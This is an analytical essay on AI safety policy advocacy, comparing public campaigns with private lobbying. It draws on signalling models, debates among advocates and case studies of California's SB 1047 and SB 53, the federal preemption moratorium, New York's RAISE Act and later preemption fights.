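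Legislators have reason to be suspicious of campaigns, because every group wants to look popular. A campaign is evidence that voters care only if it would have been harder to produce had they not cared.

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that AI safety matters to voters in the district. If it does, there is a 60% chance that constituents will contact the office in large numbers. If it does not, the chance is 10%. Out of 100 such districts, the issue would matter in 20, and 12 of those would produce heavy contact. It would not matter in the other 80, but 8 of those would also produce heavy contact. The issue would therefore matter in 12 of the 20 districts with heavy contact, so heavy contact raises the legislator's estimate from 20% to 60%.

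Then a campaign group releases a tool that lets people email their representative with two clicks. Each of the 80 indifferent districts now has a 40% chance of producing heavy contact, so 32 of them do, along with the same 12 concerned districts as before. The issue matters in only 12 of these 44 districts, so a legislator who receives heavy contact estimates about a 27% chance that it matters in theirs. If the tool also raised the chance of heavy contact in concerned districts to 90%, the estimate would still be only 36%.

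A lack of letters is also evidence. Before the tool existed, a legislator who heard little would have lowered the estimate from 20% to 10%. A group that calls for many letters and gets few may therefore harm itself.

The example leaves out that a campaign can change what voters in the district care about. If they hear about AI risk from the campaign and start to care, the initial 20% becomes too low, and the legislator may later learn this from polls or town meetings. Field experiments could test whether real legislators discount easy messages this sharply.

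### How campaigns and lobbying work together

Hall and Deardorff also considered how a public campaign affects different legislators. In their example, the American Lung Association makes parents of children with asthma more worried about air pollution. Legislators with firm positions do not change sides, but one who already wants cleaner air now has a reason to work harder and claim credit, while a committed opponent may do less to weaken pollution rules in case parents notice. Only a legislator near the middle is likely to vote differently, so counting votes would miss much of a campaign's effect.

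Public and private advocacy may complement each other. A public campaign gives allies in government a reason to spend time on AI, and private help lets them get more done in that time. A good draft bill can sit unused if no legislator has a reason to work on it, and allies who want to act may be unprepared if a group has public support but no draft to offer them.

Wolton's *Lobbying, Inside and Out* presents a formal model of private and public lobbying together. A politician decides how ambitious a reform should be, while one interest group wants change and another defends the status quo. Each group uses private lobbying to shape the proposal's content and public lobbying to affect whether it survives. In the model's outcome, spending on private lobbying is associated with compromise, which reflects the power of the group defending the status quo. Public lobbying is associated with comprehensive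 reform and reflects the power of the group that wants change.

Wolton's result suggests that the activity around a bill is an unreliable guide to who influenced it. A politician may make a sweeping proposal because they already know its supporters are strong, in which case the noisy campaign that accompanies it did not cause its scope. Likewise, a modest law that follows extensive quiet lobbying may reflect concessions to industry, even if safety groups attended many of the same meetings.

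### Whether to build a movement

Holly Elmore, who went on to lead PauseAI US, made an early case for public advocacy in 2023. She thought that AI safety was using only half of the available methods. She argued that voters who cared about AI would give politicians a reason to resist industry lobbyists, and that companies worried about their image would be readier to let outsiders test their models. Her main comparison was with animal welfare. The Humane League negotiates with food companies but also protests against them, and more radical activists may break into farms and film the animals. Companies are more willing to cooperate when they know they could face these tactics instead.

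Some of Elmore's colleagues objected that a demand to pause AI was neither specific nor realistic. She answered that advocates need to convey what a policy is for, since legislators will debate and rewrite any draft. "Regulate AI" could mean almost anything, but she thought "pause AI" would be hard to misread in a harmful way. A pause would also require companies to show that their systems were safe, instead of leaving critics to show that they were dangerous.

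Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) argued that this confidence was misplaced. Politicians who hear that people want AI regulation can satisfy them with a law that does little about safety. A movement can reward or punish politicians over a particular law only if its members can tell whether the law gives them what they want, which is difficult in AI safety because nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because road deaths showed whether they were succeeding.

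He also expected useful policies to change faster than a movement could. For example, campaigners who had organised around a limit on the computing power used to train a model would end up with an unworkable demand. Meanwhile, people who joined because of jobs, inequality or dislike of technology companies might take over the movement.

The history of the field's demands only partly supports Leicht's argument. The Future of Life Institute went from calling for a six-month pause to calling for a prohibition on superintelligence without losing its supporters, though signing a letter commits people to much less than joining a movement. A ban on superintelligence also doesn't depend on a technical threshold that will soon be out of date. One reader of Leicht's essay pointed out that the coalition behind Brexit later reassembled around new demands, under the same leader, by arguing that elites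 had thwarted the original demand. But the reader agreed that ever-expanding demands rarely produce good policy.

Leicht's most distinctive objection is that funding a movement could discredit support that already exists. He argues that 99 senators voted to remove the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 because they believed the opposition was genuine. If AI safety funders had first paid to build a movement among right-wing populists, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the opposition as manufactured. As with the email tool, once legislators learn that organisers can generate messages without much public concern behind them, they discount all messages, including those from people who would have written anyway.

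PauseAI's campaign against the moratorium complicates this argument, because the opposition still looked genuine. Leicht's explanation is that PauseAI contributed very little compared with Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster and former adviser to President Trump. If so, some organised activity can still coexist with credible public support. The danger probably depends on how much of the support comes from the organisers and how openly they work.

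Critics accused Leicht of wanting to keep the public out. He replied that he welcomed public engagement and opposed only efforts to create it strategically. He preferred narrow organisations that speak for a real constituency, such as Encode, which combined its role as a youth group with campaigns against AI-generated images of child abuse. Workers and artists could have similar groups. Capture by other causes would be less of a problem for these groups, since each would already have its own cause. But they could still face accusations of manufactured support if the same few donors paid for all of them.

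Other writers draw the opposite conclusion from the public's mixed concerns. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* calls on the field to meet people in unions, churches and town halls and build on shared worries such as the concentration of power. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after a violent attack that it linked to "doomer" ideas, suggests that the field raised the alarm before it had a broad coalition to channel people's fear and anger into politics. If people will become angry about AI whatever safety groups do, not engaging with the public is also risky. Leicht's advice is strongest if safety groups can use existing public support without building a movement, as he thought in 2025 they could.

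### Quiet work in the executive branch

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), thinks the field underestimates private work with the executive. He would rather brief the two or three people who matter there than try to persuade a whole parliament, because France's president has great power and most French AI policy follows from EU law. International bodies such as the G7 are also made up mostly of governments, and officials decide how strictly to enforce the laws that legislatures pass.

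Segerie began with what he calls the "bazooka", delivering an urgent message whatever the other person wanted to discuss. He now prefers to start as a "useful assistant". He finds out what an official is working on that month, sends a short note or introduces a helpful contact, and waits. Weeks or months later, the official may ask about something closer to Segerie's real concern, and by then has reason to trust him.

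This is a legislative subsidy adapted for officials. Segerie supplies information, labour and political intelligence, for instance by telling an adviser that a measure carries little political risk because another official document has already used the same language. Under the subsidy model, the drawback is that much of his early help goes to other people's priorities, and it advances his own only if the official later calls him and still has the job. Segerie acknowledges that an election can suddenly end this kind of access, whereas support in a legislature or among the public tends to last longer.

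Another risk is that the adviser never says anything unwelcome. Someone who has spent a year becoming useful has more to lose by giving a blunt warning than someone who came for a single meeting. A colleague in France told Segerie that trusted advisers could slow policy down for this reason, and recommended explaining one's actual views and reasoning from the start. Segerie agrees that advisers must eventually say what they believe or become sycophants, but his approach lets them decide when.

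Segerie measures success partly by how often official documents adopt his recommendations. According to Segerie, Gabriel Alfour, who originated ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, objects that officials adopt language they already find acceptable, so a high count may show that the insider has adapted to the government. Preference attainment has the same weakness as a measure of influence.

Segerie can answer part of this, because a proposal that everyone would accept may still be missing if nobody has thought of it. He says CeSIA helped add questions about whistleblower protection to an international reporting framework for AI companies. If nobody else would have suggested those questions, CeSIA had influence, even if the questions were uncontroversial. But Alfour's point still implies that such successes are weak evidence of whether quiet work can make a government accept something it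 now considers extreme, such as stopping the development of superintelligence.

Alfour's alternative also needs evidence. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) argues that most policymakers have never heard of the danger, while think tanks behave as if policymakers had heard the case and needed persuading. Alfour recalls that before ControlAI started its campaign, experts warned that politicians could not bear to hear about extinction or binding regulation. In the discussion of the post, a critic replied that signatures from 35 MPs were not good evidence that the approach worked, and a defender pointed to more than 150 briefings and two debates in the House of Lords. The signatures do show that the experts' warning was too general, since some politicians heard the message and endorsed it publicly, but not that the government changed its policy.

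Segerie has since moved closer to Alfour on this question. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), he describes policymakers as first becoming aware that serious people see a problem, then believing it themselves, then giving active support, and finally being willing to accept political harm. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums were not yet aware. He does not expect one conversation to change much, and wants several independent people to repeat the message. He and Alfour still disagree, mainly about which officials to approach and how soon to be blunt.

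### Moderates and radicals

Some of the dispute over tactics comes from a technical disagreement. Moderates seek improvements that companies or governments might accept soon, such as audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Radicals want to halt the development of the most dangerous systems. Segerie suggests that moderates tend to trust layers of imperfect safeguards, while radicals expect a sufficiently capable AI to get past all the layers in the same way.

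Suppose each of four safeguards fails one time in ten. All four fail together only once in 10,000 times if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if a single cause defeats them all, in which case three of the four add nothing. A moderate who believes the failures are mostly independent sees a whistleblower law as real progress, while a radical who expects a common cause may regard the same law as a distraction. Evidence about lobbying would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how safeguards fail.

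Elmore and Leicht also disagree about how radicals affect moderates' chances of success. A radical flank effect can be positive, when extreme demands make moderate ones look reasonable, or negative, when they discredit the whole cause. Elmore expects a positive effect. She argues that open support for a pause makes weaker measures less controversial, and that radical vegans have made it easier for other animal advocates to gain access to institutions. Leicht accepts that activists can help moderates, but only where people see the two as clearly separate. He doubts that people would see them that way in AI safety, where both may share funders and few outsiders know who belongs to which group.

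Elmore thought that as more people formed their own opinions about AI risk, they would be less likely to judge the whole field by one group's behaviour. By that reasoning, the events of 2026 should have reduced the danger of such judgments, because politicians have now heard about AI risk from company executives, their employees and legislators in several countries. But shared funding still gives opponents a link between groups to point to, however well informed the audience is.

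A related argument concerns how much advocates should ask for. In *tlevin's Shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong, a grant-maker in AI governance complained that advocates relied too heavily on the idea of shifting the Overton window and neglected other possibilities, such as "poisoning the well". A participant replied that legislators do not generally put credibility and consensus first, though the executive branch may do so to some degree. The participant added that Washington's legislative culture favoured large requests over small wins, and could not think of an influential advocate there who had succeeded with the opposite strategy. California's SB 53 is a counterexample, although its vetoed predecessor may have helped by starting the negotiation.

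Being radical or moderate may also affect how an advocate thinks. People who work on small changes have reason to learn how each company operates and to stay on speaking terms with its staff. Some moderates suspect that radicals treat companies as villains without distinguishing between them. A PauseAI volunteer with a background in machine learning disputed this, noting that one of the group's campaigns was about Google DeepMind's failure to keep specific promises about testing. But the volunteer admitted that real conversations with people at the leading companies had become harder.

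### Capture and self-censorship

Private lobbying can give industry an advantage without corrupting anyone. In Hall and Deardorff's model, groups that can afford more research and staff can give their allies more help. Legislators then spend more time on those groups' issues while sincerely following their own convictions, and citizens are represented unequally as a result. Non-profits can give useful help too, but the model gives no reason to expect them to match a wealthy industry. In 2023, 84 of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI were with industry, according to a Corporate Europe Observatory count cited by Segerie.

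Closed meetings can also use up time when a government might have acted. Kak and Myers West, who head the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the US Senate's nine private "insight forums" on AI a stalling tactic. In their view, the forums diverted momentum for regulation into a process dominated by companies, which produced a roadmap instead of enforceable rules. MIRI's Malo Bourgon, by contrast, came away from one of the forums encouraged. Both reactions are understandable, since an advocate can gain access to a process that is unlikely to produce a law.

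Elmore worried that safety researchers who rely on AI companies for salaries or model access might come to share the companies' assumptions, and that outsiders might wonder why anyone would help build something they consider so dangerous. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) urges company employees to say so openly if they would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence to the current race. Their silence lets politicians assume that the people closest to the technology are content.

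Independent groups also avoid speaking plainly about extreme risks. Segerie says that almost all the think tanks whose staff talk freely with him about extinction obscure the subject in public, and that CeSIA once removed the page about risks from its own website. He describes a joint submission to an international consultation by around ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for "red lines" on AI. The text repeatedly mentioned unacceptable risks but did not name any. Its drafters wanted to start a dialogue and feared that officials would dismiss a letter that mentioned something they did not believe in. CeSIA spent two weeks deciding, then declined to sign and sent its own submission.

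Segerie examined 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI and found that 15 mentioned superintelligence and one mentioned "takeover". This suggests that officials rarely hear about such risks, but it is weak evidence that the organisations censored themselves, because most of them may never have believed in the risks.

Private advocates can reasonably leave out extinction risk when their request does not depend on it. A legislator can support whistleblower protection, for example, because employees deserve it. The omission becomes a problem when the request makes sense only in light of the risk, or when officials later have to decide how strictly to enforce a rule whose purpose nobody explained to them. Public advocates also adjust what they say, though usually by simplifying their message.

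### Polarisation and shared reputations

Elmore considered polarisation the greatest danger of public advocacy. If Donald Trump adopted the slogan "Pause AI", she wrote in 2023, his opponents might start to support faster development simply to oppose him. She thought that a bipartisan coalition would reduce the risk but could not remove it, and that AI would become a partisan issue whether or not the field got involved. Segerie argued in 2026 that AI had already become partisan, so fear of polarisation was no longer a good reason to avoid advocacy. That goes too far, because a partisan issue can become more partisan, and an AI bill would still need some Republican votes in the Senate.

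Private lobbying can also help make an issue partisan. Groups that follow Hall and Deardorff's logic will give most of their help to their strongest allies. If those allies belong mainly to one party, the other party will come to see the issue as its opponents' cause. An advocate who needs votes from both parties may have to spend time on weaker allies, even though each hour with them achieves less.

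*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* suggests that advocates cannot avoid politics while asking for treaties and controls on computer chips, but should keep quiet about issues like immigration or the Middle East, where their opinions damage their credibility without helping AI safety. A professional lobbying group can easily follow this advice, but a mass movement can hardly enforce it, and its members may have joined because they connect AI with other causes. *The current AI strategic landscape* also warns of a left-right split, but its author has no interest in pretending to be a conservative. That is a fair objection to asking individuals to disguise their politics, though organisations can still recruit people who sincerely hold different views.

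Advocates also disagree about whether one group's failure makes officials less willing to meet others. Segerie worried that it does. Elmore thought this fear was exaggerated, because most newcomers to Washington were at about the stage its established AI experts had been at five years earlier, and would learn. A legislature has hundreds of members, so newcomers can have some bad meetings there and learn from them. Segerie's concern is more convincing for the executive, where perhaps three or four connected people handle AI and may remember a clumsy visitor for years.

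Mistakes in private advocacy are also hard to correct. When a public campaign exaggerates, critics reply and other groups can distance themselves from it. But an official whom an advocate misleads in a private meeting may stop answering emails from anyone who seems to belong to the same field, and other groups then lose access without learning why. The colleague who warned Segerie about trusted advisers also raised this problem, which weakens the common assumption that private advocacy is safer.

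Hall and Deardorff note that lying can ruin a lobbyist in Congress, but the punishment falls on the person who lied. It spreads to a whole field when officials cannot tell its members apart or when the members share a visible link, such as money. Leicht's example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor to AI safety work who went to prison for fraud. His crimes had nothing to do with AI policy or either kind of advocacy, but Leicht thinks they damaged the whole field's reputation.

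## Case studies of bills fought over in public

Four contests over AI legislation in 2024 and 2025 produced enough letters, amendments and votes for outsiders to partly trace the process from request to decision. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one AI safety bill, SB 1047, and signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later. The U.S. Senate removed a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that removed much of it.

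### SB 1047

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. By June it covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). Before training such a model, a developer would have to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The bill also required outside audits from 2028 and created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee developers. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

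The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, which in California means that they helped to develop it and lobbied for it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Hollywood actors publicly supported it, Bengio in an article for Fortune. The legislature's committee staff also drew on public advocacy, opening their analysis of the bill with three paragraphs from "A Right to Warn", an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight.

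The bill's opponents were at least as vocal as its supporters. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator warned that it would stifle small companies. They also said developers could go to jail if others misused their models, a claim that Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* calls misleading. In all, 165 companies and organisations registered opposition, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Nancy Pelosi and other Californian members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him.

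Companies also wrote directly to legislators, and their letters later became public, so outsiders can compare them with the companies' public statements. In July, Anthropic (2024) sent the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee a seven-page list of changes that would win its support. It wanted companies to design and publish their own safety protocols, and the state to enforce only honesty about them. After a catastrophe, courts would consider the quality of a company's protocol when deciding whether it was liable. Legislators amended the bill in August, and Wiener said he had taken Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). A week later, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had requested.

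| What Anthropic requested in July 2024 | What it reported in August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Granted, though another agency took over some of its powers |
| Limit enforcement before any harm occurs | Mostly granted, though the attorney general could still seek court orders |
| Make the quality of a safety protocol count in deciding liability | Granted |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Not granted |
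| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents | Not granted |
| Narrow the protection of whistleblowers | Not granted |

Anthropic now thought that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Its requests show how far the companies' practical concerns differed from the public argument. Some of the opposition's messages focused mainly on the supposed threat of jail, but Anthropic listed removing criminal penalties among its minor requests. It also told Newsom that the bill would largely exempt smaller companies, which contradicted the main public objection.

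Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought the bill while insisting that they supported reasonable regulation, according to Pluribus News. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's emphasis on safety but argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). This was a slight exaggeration, since OpenAI had objected to state agencies handling risks from biological and nuclear weapons. But no amendment could have satisfied OpenAI, because it objected to California regulating frontier models at all.

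The companies were divided over the bill. Elon Musk's xAI supported it, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author also backed the bill. The August amendments did not satisfy the bill's critics in Congress. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements in a letter to the Assembly's speaker but said substantial problems remained.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used for anything risky. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

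The sponsors had limited the bill to very expensive models to protect small companies, but Newsom gave that limit as a reason for the veto. Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that Wiener would have welcomed these objections while he could still change the bill. His complaint suggests that the sponsors had negotiated with the legislature and the companies for months without learning what Newsom wanted.

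Transformer argues that Newsom vetoed the bill because he gave in to industry pressure. Opposition from senior Democrats in Washington may have mattered as much, because it gave him political cover. He may also have vetoed the bill for the reasons he gave in writing. Anthropic blamed the bill's supporters for part of the opposition, saying they had waited until very late to remove burdens that did little for safety. The letters are not enough to determine which explanation is right, but Newsom's later decision on SB 53 provides some evidence.

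### The federal moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill containing a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans, led on this issue by Ted Cruz of Texas, made it a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Special rules for budget bills prevented Democrats from filibustering, so the clause's opponents needed Republican votes.

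Much of the opposition was public and came from people with little connection to AI safety. Forty state attorneys general signed a letter against the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors signed another. Parents' groups wanted states to be able to regulate chatbots that talk to children. Musicians wanted to keep laws like Tennessee's, which protects artists from AI imitations of their voices. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in the New York Times that a ten-year ban was too blunt. AI safety groups also lobbied against the clause, and 80,000 Hours lists preventing preemption as part of Americans for Responsible Innovation's work.

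The decisive bargaining was private, between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. They agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws on children's safety and artists' likenesses. Blackburn abandoned the compromise within about a day, after critics of the moratorium attacked it as too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

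The margin overstates how many senators originally opposed the moratorium, since Cruz himself voted to remove it once he had lost. The compromise is better evidence of who had influence. Cruz needed votes, and he offered concessions to child-safety advocates and artists, presumably because he thought their objections were losing him support. He offered nothing comparable on catastrophic risk, such as an exemption for laws on frontier models.

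State officials, child-safety advocates and artists deserve most of the credit for defeating the moratorium. The officials had a direct interest in keeping their powers, and many belonged to the party that controlled the Senate. The pivotal senator shared the other two groups' concerns and said so. AI safety groups may have alerted other organisations to the clause, supplied arguments or kept the coalition together, and such work would leave few traces. But the moratorium would probably have failed without AI safety groups, and it is much harder to argue that they could have defeated it alone.

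Leicht's argument that the opposition succeeded because it looked genuine fits this record, but so does the simpler explanation that a Republican Congress was reluctant to take powers away from Republican states. The result mattered a great deal to AI safety groups because the moratorium could have blocked the bills they were sponsoring in California and New York.

### SB 53

Wiener began again in January 2025 with a placeholder bill, SB 53, while he waited for a report from a panel of experts that Newsom had convened after the veto. The panel included Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. Its final report in June recommended much of what Newsom had vetoed, according to Transformer, but hardly discussed legal liability. Wiener's office then changed SB 53 to follow the report more closely, according to Tech Policy Press. The bill relied mainly on transparency,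 but would also make large developers follow the safety policies they published.

Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill again, this time with the Secure AI Project. In August, Encode (2025) sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a coalition letter supporting the bill. Labour and civil society groups also backed it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the technology industry groups Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it.

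Industry was much quieter than in 2024. According to Transformer, companies complained mostly in Wiener's office, saying that the bill would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that Anthropic gave the office technical help. Anthropic also endorsed the bill publicly, so its public and private positions appear to have matched.

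OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, wrote to Newsom as the company's head of global affairs. He asked California to treat a company as complying with the state's requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. He described this as "harmonizing" California's rules with those of other democracies, and did not mention SB 53. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the EU code and was already working with the federal agency, so his proposal would have added little to the commitments it had already made.

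Lehane's defenders could reply that duplicate rules waste money without making anyone safer. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suspected that OpenAI mainly wanted fewer bills, and pointed out that it had never set out a coherent plan for federal regulation. The final law contains a much narrower version of Lehane's idea, which lets state officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents.

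Legislators made most of the important changes between 29 August and 5 September, and nearly all of them favoured the companies.

| Provision | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Annual revenue above which a company has the fullest duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees and contractors | Employees in critical safety roles |
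| Theft of, or tampering with, a model's core code | Reportable if it could create a safety risk | Reportable only if it causes injury or death |
| Deaths or injuries that count as a catastrophe | 100 | 50 |

The last change made the law stricter. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, had asked Wiener at a hearing why the threshold should be as high as 100 deaths. Other amendments closely match what companies had said in private. Legislators stopped cities and counties from regulating frontier models, which partly addressed the complaint about a patchwork of rules. They also let companies send the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for models used only internally, instead of making those assessments public.

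Nobody outside the negotiations can say who obtained each change. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics took part in the discussions. But when the newspaper asked who had requested particular edits, Wiener's staff said they could not answer. A second article in the newspaper reports that Wiener made or accepted the limits on whistleblower protection while bargaining with industry, although Newsom's panel had recommended also covering contractors and third parties.

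The public part of the process was shorter. Because the Assembly had changed the bill so much, Bauer-Kahan's committee heard it again on 11 September. She allowed two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 the next day, and the Senate agreed to the changes 29 to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0 in May, before Wiener added the transparency requirements. Newsom signed the law on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

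Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 casts doubt on one of his reasons for rejecting SB 1047. He had complained that SB 1047 focused on the largest models, but SB 53 was even narrower, because it considered a company's revenue as well as the computing power used to train its models. He could still argue that a narrow law is reasonable if it only requires transparency, but not if it imposes liability. Even so, he seems to have cared more about how much the bills demanded of companies than about which models they covered.

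The final law also looks a lot like what Anthropic requested in July 2024. Companies write and publish their own safety plans, and the state mainly enforces honesty and compliance. Companies have 15 days to report most serious incidents, as Anthropic had wanted. The main omission is liability for catastrophes, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. The similarity could mean that Anthropic had a lot of influence, or that it had proposed something close to the compromise legislators would have reached anyway.

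Supporters of public advocacy can argue that the fight over SB 1047 made SB 53 possible by producing a coalition, forcing companies to explain what rules they could accept, and leading Newsom to convene the panel. Supporters of private advocacy can point to the governor's office, which stayed out of SB 1047 but brokered the final terms of SB 53. SB 53 may also have passed because it required little of companies. Senator Scott Wiener's office described the bill as turning their voluntary commitments into law. These explanations are compatible, and the record doesn't show how much each contributed.

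### OpenAI's subpoenas

While SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI served subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) on non-profits that had criticised the company. It issued them in its court case against Elon Musk, who was suing to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Transformer's weekly briefing *SB 53 might actually pass* mentioned the subpoenas in its subtitle.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to his home during dinner. According to Calvin, OpenAI demanded Encode's private communications about SB 53 and information about any links to Elon Musk. He thought OpenAI was using its lawsuit with Musk to intimidate critics.

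Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had joined the dispute by filing a brief supporting Musk's side, and he described subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups that opposed its restructuring and whether Musk was coordinating them. This explains the questions about Musk and money better than the request about SB 53, because Encode had worked on AI legislation in California before it filed the brief. Some OpenAI staff were uncomfortable, and Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas.

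Whatever OpenAI's motive, responding to a subpoena takes lawyers and time, and a small non-profit has less of both than a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The groups became targets after opposing OpenAI openly, so this burden is mainly a risk of public advocacy. But OpenAI also demanded messages about SB 53, which could affect private advocacy, since legislative staff may write less freely to a group if they think a company could later obtain the correspondence. The subpoenas did not stop Encode from campaigning or Newsom from signing the bill. It is unknown whether they discouraged other groups from speaking out.

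### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblyman Alex Bores sponsored it. According to 80,000 Hours, the Secure AI Project played a leading role. Like SB 53, the act applied to the largest developers and required safety plans and incident reports, but it was stricter in several ways. Companies would have to report an incident that increased the risk of serious harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. State officials could read most of what companies redacted from their published plans. Fines could reach $30 million for repeat violations.

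AI safety advocates publicly praised these differences. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told the San Francisco Public Press that the theft of a model's core code should be a "huge red flag" for the authorities, and that New York had closed a gap that California left open. Technology companies and investors opposed the act, and an industry-funded super PAC later targeted Bores when he ran for Congress.

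The most important private advocacy came after the legislature had voted. In New York, a governor can negotiate changes with a bill's sponsors before signing it, and the legislature then passes the changes the following year. Hochul waited until December, and under the agreement she reached with the sponsors, the highest fine for a repeat violation fell from $30 million to $3 million and much of the text now followed California's SB 53. The sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, far shorter than California's, and obtained a new state office to oversee developers.

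In the autumn the San Francisco Public Press had suggested that New York's bill might have withstood industry lobbying better than California's. That looked premature after Hochul changed the bill. Lobbying may explain her changes, since companies had months to approach her after the public debate ended. But she also had her own good reason to copy California, because companies could then follow similar rules in both states. Frontier companies had by then shown with SB 53 that they could accept a law of this kind, which probably made it easier for her to sign and harder for the sponsors to insist on more.

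Hochul signed the act about a week after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Federal pressure did not deter her from signing, though it may have made it more attractive to use a text that another large state had already adopted.

### What the comparison leaves open

The documents on these contests are available because each contest became famous. The sample therefore leaves out bills that legislators quietly dropped in committee and provisions inserted without a fight. It cannot show how often public or private advocacy succeeds, or which succeeds more often.

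The cases also affected one another. Wiener drew on the failure of SB 1047 when he wrote SB 53, Hochul borrowed from SB 53 when she revised the RAISE Act, and the moratorium could have made both laws unenforceable if it had passed. Three favourable outcomes out of four are therefore much weaker evidence than they would be if the cases were independent. The count also doesn't reflect how much each side gave up. The RAISE Act could be called a success because it became law, or a defeat because Hochul removed so much from it.

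SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, signed in 2025, come closest to a controlled comparison. They had the same author, the same governor and two of their three sponsors in common. But SB 53 was weaker and met quieter opposition, an expert panel had endorsed its approach, and the governor's office joined the negotiations. Any one of these differences might have been enough to win the governor's signature, but there is no way to tell which without another bill that differed in only one of them.

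### The federal fight in 2026

The effort to override state AI laws continued after the moratorium was defeated. Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued each time that the executive branch had no power to preempt state law.

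Congress can override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Risk transparency and incident reporting are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The bill would also stop California from restoring the audit requirement that Wiener dropped in 2025.

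The bill would leave some other state laws in place, including protections for children, which could divide the coalition that defeated the moratorium. Child-safety advocates had reason to fight the moratorium because it threatened their laws, but they would have less reason to help AI safety groups defend rules on frontier models if the preemption clause spared those laws.

They were still working together in September 2026, when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to the Senate from 20 organisations and five individuals (ARI 2026). More than half of the organisations, including Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, work mainly on other causes. The signatories wanted the government to set binding safety standards, independent evaluators to examine advanced models, and Congress to let states go further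 than federal law. They called these demands a minimum, so people with much larger ambitions could support them. Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed, although his institute prefers an international halt.

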